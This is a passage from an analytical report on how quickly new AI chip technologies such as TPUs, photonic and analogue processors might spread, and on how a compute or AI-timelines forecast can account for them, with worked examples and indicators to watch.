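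Ten years later, in the last quarter of 2025, TPUs made up about 22% of the capacity in Voronoi's count. The 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs delivered in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 800,000 chips, are again about 22% of the market if the whole market grew on trend. If TPUs had started at 0.1% in 2015, their capacity would have grown by a factor of about 1.75 a year relative to other chips. Their real starting share was probably higher, because the market was tiny, so their relative growth was probably slower. A new technology that doubled its capacity relative to other hardware every year for seven years would therefore grow faster than TPUs, the best digital precedent.

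For most of that decade, though, Google kept TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. It has since begun selling whole systems, and SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Anthropic has also arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. TPUs might have spread faster if Google had sold them earlier.

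No other challenger had reached 10% of new capacity by the end of 2025. AMD and Amazon each had about 5%, and Huawei had 3%. Meta and Microsoft have their own chips, but Epoch AI notes that they make far fewer than Google or Amazon. OpenAI's first chip began shipping only in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

Jonathan Ross, one of Jouppi's co-authors, founded Groq in 2016. Groq first sold chips, then switched mainly to selling access to models that ran on them. In December 2025, after nine years of trying to win customers from Nvidia, it licensed its technology to Nvidia, reportedly for $20 billion. Within three months, by March 2026, Nvidia had announced a Groq accelerator as part of its Vera Rubin platform, as Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) reports. Cerebras, which stayed independent, showed its first wafer-sized chip in 2019 and got OpenAI's 750-megawatt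 order in 2026.

Chips with a model wired in are newer. The start-up Taalas announced one in February 2026 that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model Meta had released 19 months earlier. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. A short turnaround matters because the chip loses much of its value once customers want a better model.

Several other start-ups closed or changed their product:

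| Company | Technology | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wave Computing | Digital | Filed for bankruptcy in 2020 |
| Graphcore | Digital, with memory on the chip | SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in |
| Untether AI | Digital, with computing beside memory | Closed in 2025 |
| Mythic | Analogue, in flash memory | Ran out of money in 2022; investors later revived it |
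| LightOn | Optical | Switched to language-model software |
| Lightmatter | Photonic | Now sells mostly optical links between chips |

These examples are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate. But the first three companies made digital chips that existing factories could produce, and they still couldn't win enough customers.

### Software and the hardware lottery

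Golden and colleagues name software as one of the main obstacles for new accelerators. PyTorch has more than 3,000 operations, but Groq and SambaNova, another maker of digital AI chips, supported only a few hundred. Groq's hardware did not support PyTorch's standard attention operation. Preparing a model to run could take more than 4,500 seconds on Groq's chips, and up to 5,000 times as long on the new accelerators as on a GPU. Getting a LLaMA model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and only versions that Groq's engineers had prepared by hand worked.

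All these chips do exact digital arithmetic. An analogue or photonic processor needs the same software, but each chip may also need to be calibrated, and the models it runs may have to tolerate noise.

Researchers have been slow to switch from Nvidia even to established rivals. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the hardware that research papers mention. Mentions of AMD's accelerators rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and those of Huawei's Ascend 910 from 137 to 213, but Nvidia remains dominant. These counts measure researchers' familiarity with each chip, not how much computing they do on it.

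Existing models are also an obstacle. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but CPUs handled large matrix multiplications badly, and the field advanced rapidly only after GPUs became available. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

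She thinks specialised chips make the problem worse. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which don't handle their unusual operations well. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that newer chips tuned for Transformers could hold back text diffusion models. One such model, LLaDA, tolerated analogue noise better than an ordinary language model did, so new hardware may look worse than it is when it runs models chosen to suit GPUs.

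Hooker acknowledges that it's hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. She predicted that the next few generations of chips would probably be able to exploit networks with irregularly scattered zeros, but in 2026 Dally still described this as a problem, because irregular patterns disrupt the orderly calculations that make GPUs efficient. So there may be useful algorithms that GPUs run poorly, but a chip designer who relies on one has to persuade customers to adopt a new model and a new machine together.

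### Factories, reliability and finance

Manufacturers need months to produce a chip even once they have a finished design. The silicon wafer takes roughly three months to make. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator ships about ten weeks after its wafer is completed and about eight weeks after packaging begins. Buyers then need several more months to install the chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* accounts for this delay when it estimates OpenAI's capacity.

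Adding production lines takes longer. TSMC's capacity for the advanced packaging that nearly all leading accelerators use has grown as follows:

| End of year | Wafers a month | Growth in the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (estimate) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

TSMC already knew the process and had customers waiting, but even in its best year it grew much less than the fivefold that the newcomer in the earlier calculation would need every year. A small company can grow faster by using a small share of existing capacity, but this gets harder as it approaches a tenth of the market, especially if its chips need materials or lasers that other manufacturers don't use. According to Hooker, hardware based on new materials typically takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

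A new processor's reliability takes time to prove. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which is about one every three hours, or one per GPU every six years. If a new processor caused ten times as many, the run would stop every 19 minutes. To measure such rare failures, a developer might have to run 1,000 processors for six months. Digital memory can also detect and correct a flipped bit, whereas an analogue weight that has drifted slightly can't be distinguished from a correct one by looking at it. Jouppi and colleagues left Nvidia's Maxwell GPU out of their comparison because not all of its memory had this kind of error correction.

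A new chip costs far less to design than to deploy at scale. Hooker, using figures from 2019, puts the design of a typical next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million and two to three years. CRN reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are working with Broadcom to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion is for one gigawatt. If an AI company failed, its lenders could rent its GPUs to someone else, but they would struggle to find another user for photonic processors that run only one company's software.

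### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

Power shortages could make buyers more willing to risk using new hardware. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a GPU, so better efficiency normally saves little money. But if a site can't get more power, a machine that does three times as much work per joule triples the site's output. Nvidia already advertises performance per megawatt. eWeek's *Everything Nvidia Just Announced at GTC 2026* (2026) repeats its claim that Rubin GPUs combined with Groq accelerators deliver up to 35 times as much inference per megawatt. But the photonic processors measured so far are less efficient than current GPUs, so a power shortage isn't yet a reason to buy them.

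A few companies also do most of the buying. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If they buy in proportion to what they own, each buys about 14% of new capacity on average, and one that spent half its budget on a new technology could give it 7% of the market. Anthropic's million TPUs, if they were all seventh-generation, would equal about half of all capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025. A new technology's share can therefore jump, which the smooth calculation above doesn't allow for. These companies also have engineers who can write software for an unusual chip, as Google did for the TPU. But several of them design their own digital chips, and a start-up would have to beat those as well.

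Most large AI models are now Transformers, so a new chip can be useful with far fewer operations than PyTorch offers. Designing a chip too narrowly around Transformers is risky, though, because the dominant model design can change, as it did early in the TPU's history. In July 2016, simple layered networks made up 61% of Google's TPU work, and LSTMs, an older design for handling sequences, made up 29%. Researchers published the Transformer the following year. TPUs remained useful because Transformers also multiply matrices, but a chip with LSTMs wired in would soon have lost most of its market.

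The lag could be shortest if Nvidia adopted the technology. The H100 was shipping by October 2022, and by January 2023 it was bringing in much more revenue than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI. If the factories were ready, a GPU with new transistors could spread about as quickly, because customers could keep their software.

### Which stages AI could shorten

Chip designers already use AI. Each time Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 basic circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports that, according to Dally, this used to take eight engineers about ten months and an AI program now does it overnight on one GPU. He says another program designs circuits that are 20% to 30% better than human designs. If a whole GPU improved that much, the gain would equal six to nine months of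 progress at 40% a year.

Google has used its AlphaChip program to arrange components on TPUs, although outside researchers dispute how much better it is than existing tools. Jeff Dean expects AI to cut the full design cycle from about 18 months to weeks, but Dally says that AI is a long way from designing a GPU without people, and that verification, which means checking that a design does what it should, is still the longest stage. The measured savings are the companies' own figures for single tasks, and neither company has reported a comparable cut in the time from first plan to finished chip.

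AI can also write software, and Golden and colleagues suggest using language models to write optimised code for new accelerators. This would help newcomers more than Nvidia, which already has the software. AI chip-design tools may help Nvidia more than newcomers, because it can train them on confidential documents from every GPU it has made.

Forethought distinguishes AI that designs better chips from AI and robots that build more of them. Only the second would speed up factory construction, and it requires machines that can do physical work. The table gives a rough schedule for a technology that already has a working processor. The times are judgements based on the cases above, and some stages would overlap.

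| Stage | Years at the usual pace | Years in a fast case | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, verification and software | 2.5 | 1 | AI |
| Making and correcting prototypes | 1.5 | 1 | Fewer mistakes; each round still waits for the factory |
| Reliability tests and customer trials | 1 | 0.5 | A buyer willing to take the risk |
| Growth to 0.1% of new capacity | 3 | 1 | One very large order |
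| Growth from 0.1% to 10% | 7 | 4 | Existing factories and a few large buyers |
| Total | 15 | 7.5 | |

Counting from late 2026, a new technology would reach a tenth of new capacity in about 2041 at the usual pace, or about 2034 in the fast case. If AI eliminated the first stage but changed nothing else, the total at the usual pace would fall only from 15 years to 12.5. Most of the time saved in the fast case comes from large buyers and existing factories.

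The fast case also requires sales to grow 7.5-fold a year for four years, three times the market's 2.5-fold growth, which no maker of lasers or new materials is likely to manage. Analogue chips made in ordinary CMOS factories have a better chance, because their developers can buy existing capacity. Nanotube and atom-thin transistors would need little new software, but their developers don't yet have a large working processor and would need years of materials research on top of either total.

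## How to put a hardware change into a compute forecast

The chance that a new technology succeeds is only one of the numbers a compute forecast needs. The forecaster also has to estimate how much extra computation the technology would supply and from what year. One way to do this is:

1. Forecast computation without the new hardware.
2. Decide whether the hardware would bring a one-off jump, faster growth or a higher ceiling.
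3. Work out how much more a developer could compute with its money, electricity and supply of chips.
4. Combine that gain with its probability.
5. Convert the result into years.
6. Check that the original forecast did not already include the gain.

As an example, take a leading developer's largest training run in 2035. All the inputs are illustrative. The developer runs 25 million GPUs for 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months. Each GPU can do 10^16 operations a second, and utilisation is 40%. The run therefore does 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times as many as Grok 4's training run.

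### A jump, a faster rate or a higher ceiling

Suppose silicon's performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year. A new technology could raise performance per dollar tenfold in 2035 and then improve at the old rate. It could instead raise growth to 1.6-fold a year from 2035. Or, if silicon stalls in 2038, it could keep growth at 1.4-fold a year. The table shows the gain in each case over a forecast without the new technology. Only the last row assumes that silicon stalls.

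| Effect | Gain in 2035 | Gain in 2040 | Gain in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Faster growth | 1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Higher ceiling | 1 | 2.0 | 10.5 |

Developers of photonic and analogue chips mostly advertise one-time jumps. The advantage from a jump shrinks if the new hardware then improves more slowly than GPUs would have. Few of these technologies have had a second commercial generation, so there is little evidence yet that they improve faster than GPUs. Lightelligence's photonic array grew from 64 by 64 weights in 2021 to 128 by 128 in 2025. The number of weights grew 41% a year, about the same as the usual estimate of GPU efficiency gains.

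Computing costs kept falling through the move to transistors without a visible change in the rate, which gives some support to the higher ceiling. A better switching device that still erases bits might beat the central estimate of the CMOS limit by a factor of 20 to 200. That would allow another 9 to 16 years of growth at 40% a year, but it would not raise a forecast for 2035 unless silicon stalled before then.

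### Which limit binds

A developer can run only as many processors as its scarcest resource allows:

processors = the smallest of (budget ÷ cost each), (electricity ÷ power each) and (factory supply)

Suppose the developer in the example has $1 trillion and 50 gigawatts, and that factories can supply it with 100 million processors. A GPU costs $20,000 and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the building, network and cooling. The new processor is as fast as a GPU but draws a tenth of the power.

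| Millions of processors | GPU | New processor, same price | New processor, a fifth of the price | The same, with more factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money allows | 50 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Electricity allows | 25 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Factories allow | 100 | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Developer can run | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| Gain in computation | – | 2-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |

A tenfold gain in energy efficiency thus only doubles the computation, because the developer runs out of money. The full tenfold gain would also require processors to be much cheaper and factories to make 2.5 times as many of them. The power figure covers the whole site. Epoch AI put an H100's share of a site's power at 1,700 watts, of which the chip draws 700. Cutting only the chip's power to 70 watts would let the site run 1.6 times as many chips.

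If money is the limit from the start, saving energy helps much less. Epoch AI expected the infrastructure that powers the GPUs for a training run to cost about 40% as much as the GPUs by 2030. A tenfold cut in power would reduce the combined cost from 1.4 times the price of the GPUs to 1.04 times. The same budget would then buy about 35% more computation, plus a little more from lower electricity bills.

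If factory capacity limits the supply of AI compute, better energy efficiency won't increase that supply, but a processor made on other production lines could, even if it were no better than a GPU. Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production after 2027 from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Extropic plans to use older production lines, and a chip made on them would add to the total supply if it could do ordinary AI work. A photonic processor that needed TSMC's advanced packaging would compete with GPUs for that packaging.

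Training can also run into limits that more processors do not remove. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the data available by 2030 would allow training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 operations. Delays set another limit. A network must process one batch of data before it can adjust its weights and start the next, so the delays in each batch add up. Epoch AI put this limit at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 operations. The tenfold gain would take the example to 10^31 operations, which is inside both ranges. Hardware with shorter delays could raise the second limit even if it did no more operations per second.

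### From a possible gain to a forecast

Suppose the chance of the full tenfold gain by 2035 is 10%. This is a round number for the arithmetic, not an estimate. There is a 90% chance of a run of 10^30 operations and a 10% chance of one of 10^31:

- The median stays at 10^30.
- The mean rises by 90%, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.
- The mean logarithm rises by 0.1, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. That is a tenth of an order of magnitude, or a factor of 1.26.

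A real forecast also has a range around 10^30. If its standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three either way, including the possible new hardware raises the median by 16% and the 90th percentile by 65%. A forecaster who publishes only the median would therefore show little of the hardware's effect.

The mean logarithm of compute is usually the best summary for forecasting AI progress, because capabilities tend to improve by similar steps with each tenfold increase in compute. The ordinary mean is better for adding up total capacity, and the 90th percentile is better for someone preparing for unusually fast progress.

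Limits on money and factories make smaller gains more likely than the full tenfold one. A forecaster can keep the 10% chance that the processor works but divide it into a 6% chance of a twofold gain in computation, a 3% chance of a fourfold gain and a 1% chance of a tenfold gain. The mean then rises by 24% instead of 90%, and the mean logarithm by 0.046 instead of 0.1.

The number of years a hardware gain is worth equals the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A tenfold gain is worth 1.4 years at the present growth rate of training compute, but nearly six years if spending levels off and only price-performance grows. Using the average logarithm of the possible outcomes, a 10% chance of that gain is worth about seven weeks in the first case and seven months in the second.

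### One trend or a model for each architecture

Some AI governance researchers object to extending a single trend. They argue that the trend tracks peak speed, although well-run training typically uses only 35% to 50% of that speed, and that chips now differ too much for one measure. They would model each architecture separately and track what limits its design, manufacture and use. Cerebras depends on TSMC's ability to connect dozens of dies across a wafer. Groq is limited by how many weights fit in on-chip memory, and GPUs by how much of their speed software can use. A forecaster would then raise an architecture's expected growth when one of its limits eased. These researchers accept that extending GPU trends may cause little error until 2028.

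Supporters of extrapolating a single trend reply that computing kept getting cheaper even though nobody could predict decades ahead which inventions would lower the cost. A long trend averages over those inventions, including past changes of substrate.

Past forecasts support using simple assumptions for the middle of the forecast. Cotra's simple assumption about hardware prices has been fairly accurate so far, while IBM's detailed study of Josephson chips missed the move to CMOS. Modeling each known architecture separately would have the same weakness, because it would leave out any architecture that nobody has listed.

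Modeling each technology separately can also make success look too likely. If a forecaster gives each of seven independent technologies a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%. Historical rates imply a chance of about 7% to 27% that a new substrate will become dominant by 2035, depending on which changes count. A forecaster should therefore set the total probability first and then divide it among the technologies. The technologies would also compete for the same buyers, so their gains don't multiply.

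But a single trend can be very imprecise. Nordhaus's growth rates after 1945 range from 1.24-fold to 2.10-fold a year, depending on the decade. Over nine years, the lowest rate gives a 7-fold gain and the highest almost 800-fold, so uncertainty about the trend can matter more than a tenfold jump. A trend in operations also doesn't capture improvements in memory, which matter a lot for inference. For inference, it is already useful to model GPUs and chips with on-chip memory separately.

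Combining the two methods risks double counting. Suppose a forecaster extends the price-performance trend of 1.49-fold a year from 2026 to 2035, which gives a 36-fold gain. If the forecaster thinks silicon alone could improve only 1.25-fold a year, or 7.5-fold in total, the forecast already includes a 4.9-fold gain from something other than silicon. Adding a tenfold jump to the trend would raise the total to 362-fold. The jump can legitimately be added to a projection for silicon alone, which gives a total of only 75-fold.

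The recent trend already consists of jumps from one chip generation to the next. If a photonic processor twice as good as a GPU arrived in place of the next GPU generation, it might only continue the trend.

A single trend is the better choice for the median forecast up to about 2030. For later years, a forecaster should project silicon separately, allow for its progress to slow, and add one capped probability for all new substrates combined.

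### When AI timelines depend on new hardware

AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, depend little on new substrates if the predicted date is before about 2030. Even in the fast case for adoption, a new technology would not supply a tenth of new capacity until about 2034. Epoch AI also finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers are already planning the sites for 2028 around existing chips.

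The shortest forecasts now centre on 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher that year, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system that would let a company replace all its human researchers. They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their main evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence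 METR found most informative.

Others doubt these dates. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. It gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that more spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, computation matters more than METR's finding suggests, but in 2027 it would still come from GPUs.

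A forecast centred on 2032 depends only slightly more on new hardware. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which yearly growth falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. The share of AI research that machines can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises. Software efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold hardware gain saves about 11 months, if it arrives in time.

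METR tested this model by varying its assumptions about software and automation but kept the compute path fixed, so the tests don't show how much a hardware slowdown would matter. In the simulations where automation comes soonest, each human or AI programmer has much less computing power than today, which would make extra hardware more valuable.

#### If spending slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the link between compute and progress directly. They measure progress by the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model, it depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves as developers spend more compute on experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of compute, then:

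growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ measures the return on experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute growth falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, the growth rates of compute and the horizon both halve.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that this slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. They assume that operations per dollar keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate, so the effect of any new hardware technology is again included in a trend rather than modeled separately.

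To test the model, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope between compute and horizon explained 91% of the variation within each model family and benchmark, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently the models used their training data. They don't consider the result decisive, because it covers only two families and the horizon levels off somewhat for the largest models. The model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. METR found faster progress without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against that assumption, though Anthropic may have used more compute for experiments.

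If the relation holds, hardware matters much more after spending slows. Hardware now provides about a quarter of the growth in training compute, so a complete stall in silicon would make each doubling of the time horizon take a third longer. If spending grew only 1.2-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, hardware would provide 65% of the growth, and a stall would make each doubling take almost three times as long. New hardware that prevented the stall could bring a late arrival date forward by many years.

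A hardware change affects a forecast more when the forecast puts more probability on late dates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast by Brendan Halstead that gave an 80% probability of an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's human programmers, before 2035. Suppose new hardware had a 10% chance of bringing the dates in the remaining 20% forward by six years. The average date would then move by 0.2 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.12 years, or about six weeks. For someone who put 60% after 2035, it would move by over four months. Forecasters with late dates therefore have more reason to study new hardware. However, superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress most, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

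#### If AI takes over chip research

Automated research could make new hardware matter after the first transformative systems rather than before them. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out AI-run hardware research. Halstead wrote that including it would make a gap of more than five years between an automated coder and AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything "quite unlikely". He therefore limited the gap to two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations.

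Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, on top of any gains from better chips. If that rough figure is right, AI could improve a great deal on silicon alone, and new substrates would mainly affect how far it could eventually improve.

Forecasters also need to check whether hardware gains count toward their milestone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. A doubling due to better chips alone would not meet this threshold.

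### Indicators to watch

How much new evidence should change the probability depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the technology will succeed than if it won't. The table starts from the illustrative 10% chance of a tenfold gain in leading training runs by 2035. The chances in the third and fourth columns are judgements, and the last two columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

| By the end of | Result | Chance if the technology will succeed | Chance if it won't | 10% becomes, if it happens | 10% becomes, if it doesn't |
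|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Independent test shows a threefold energy saving over a fully loaded current GPU on a useful AI task | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| 2028 | Language model with at least a billion weights runs accurately on non-CMOS multipliers and beats a GPU rack on energy and cost | 60% | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| 2029 | Large buyer orders at least 0.1% of a year's new AI capacity | 70% | 10% | 44% | 4% |
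| 2031 | New substrate supplies 0.1% of new capacity | 95% | 10% | 51% | Under 1% |

Each row starts again from 10%. The results overlap, because a buyer will probably not place a large order until a processor has passed the earlier tests. Multiplying all four changes together would therefore count some evidence twice. All four results could come from inference hardware, so a test of training would be stronger evidence for this forecast. The second row's result should count for less if the processor can't rewrite its weights quickly.

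A company's own announcement should change the probability much less. If Snowcap delivers the basic superconducting chip it planned for the end of 2026, the probability should rise by a percentage point at most, because a working chip would provide little evidence about memory or cooling. An independent energy measurement of Extropic's Z1 in 2027 would count towards the first row only if it compared the Z1 with a current GPU on a useful task.

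The estimate should also depend on how fast GPUs improve. A technology five years from launch needs an 11-fold lead today if GPUs gain 29% a year, but only a 6-fold lead if they gain 15%. If two Nvidia generations after Rubin gain less than 15% a year at the same precision, it might be reasonable to raise a 10% estimate for 2035 to about 13%. The estimate for 2045 should rise more, because a new technology would have time to spread by then.

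Faster chip design would matter less for 2035. If by 2028 Nvidia or Google had cut the time from first plan to finished chip from about 18 months to six, the date given by the usual adoption schedule would move about a year earlier, from 2041 to 2040. Evidence that AI was also speeding up factory construction should move the date much further.
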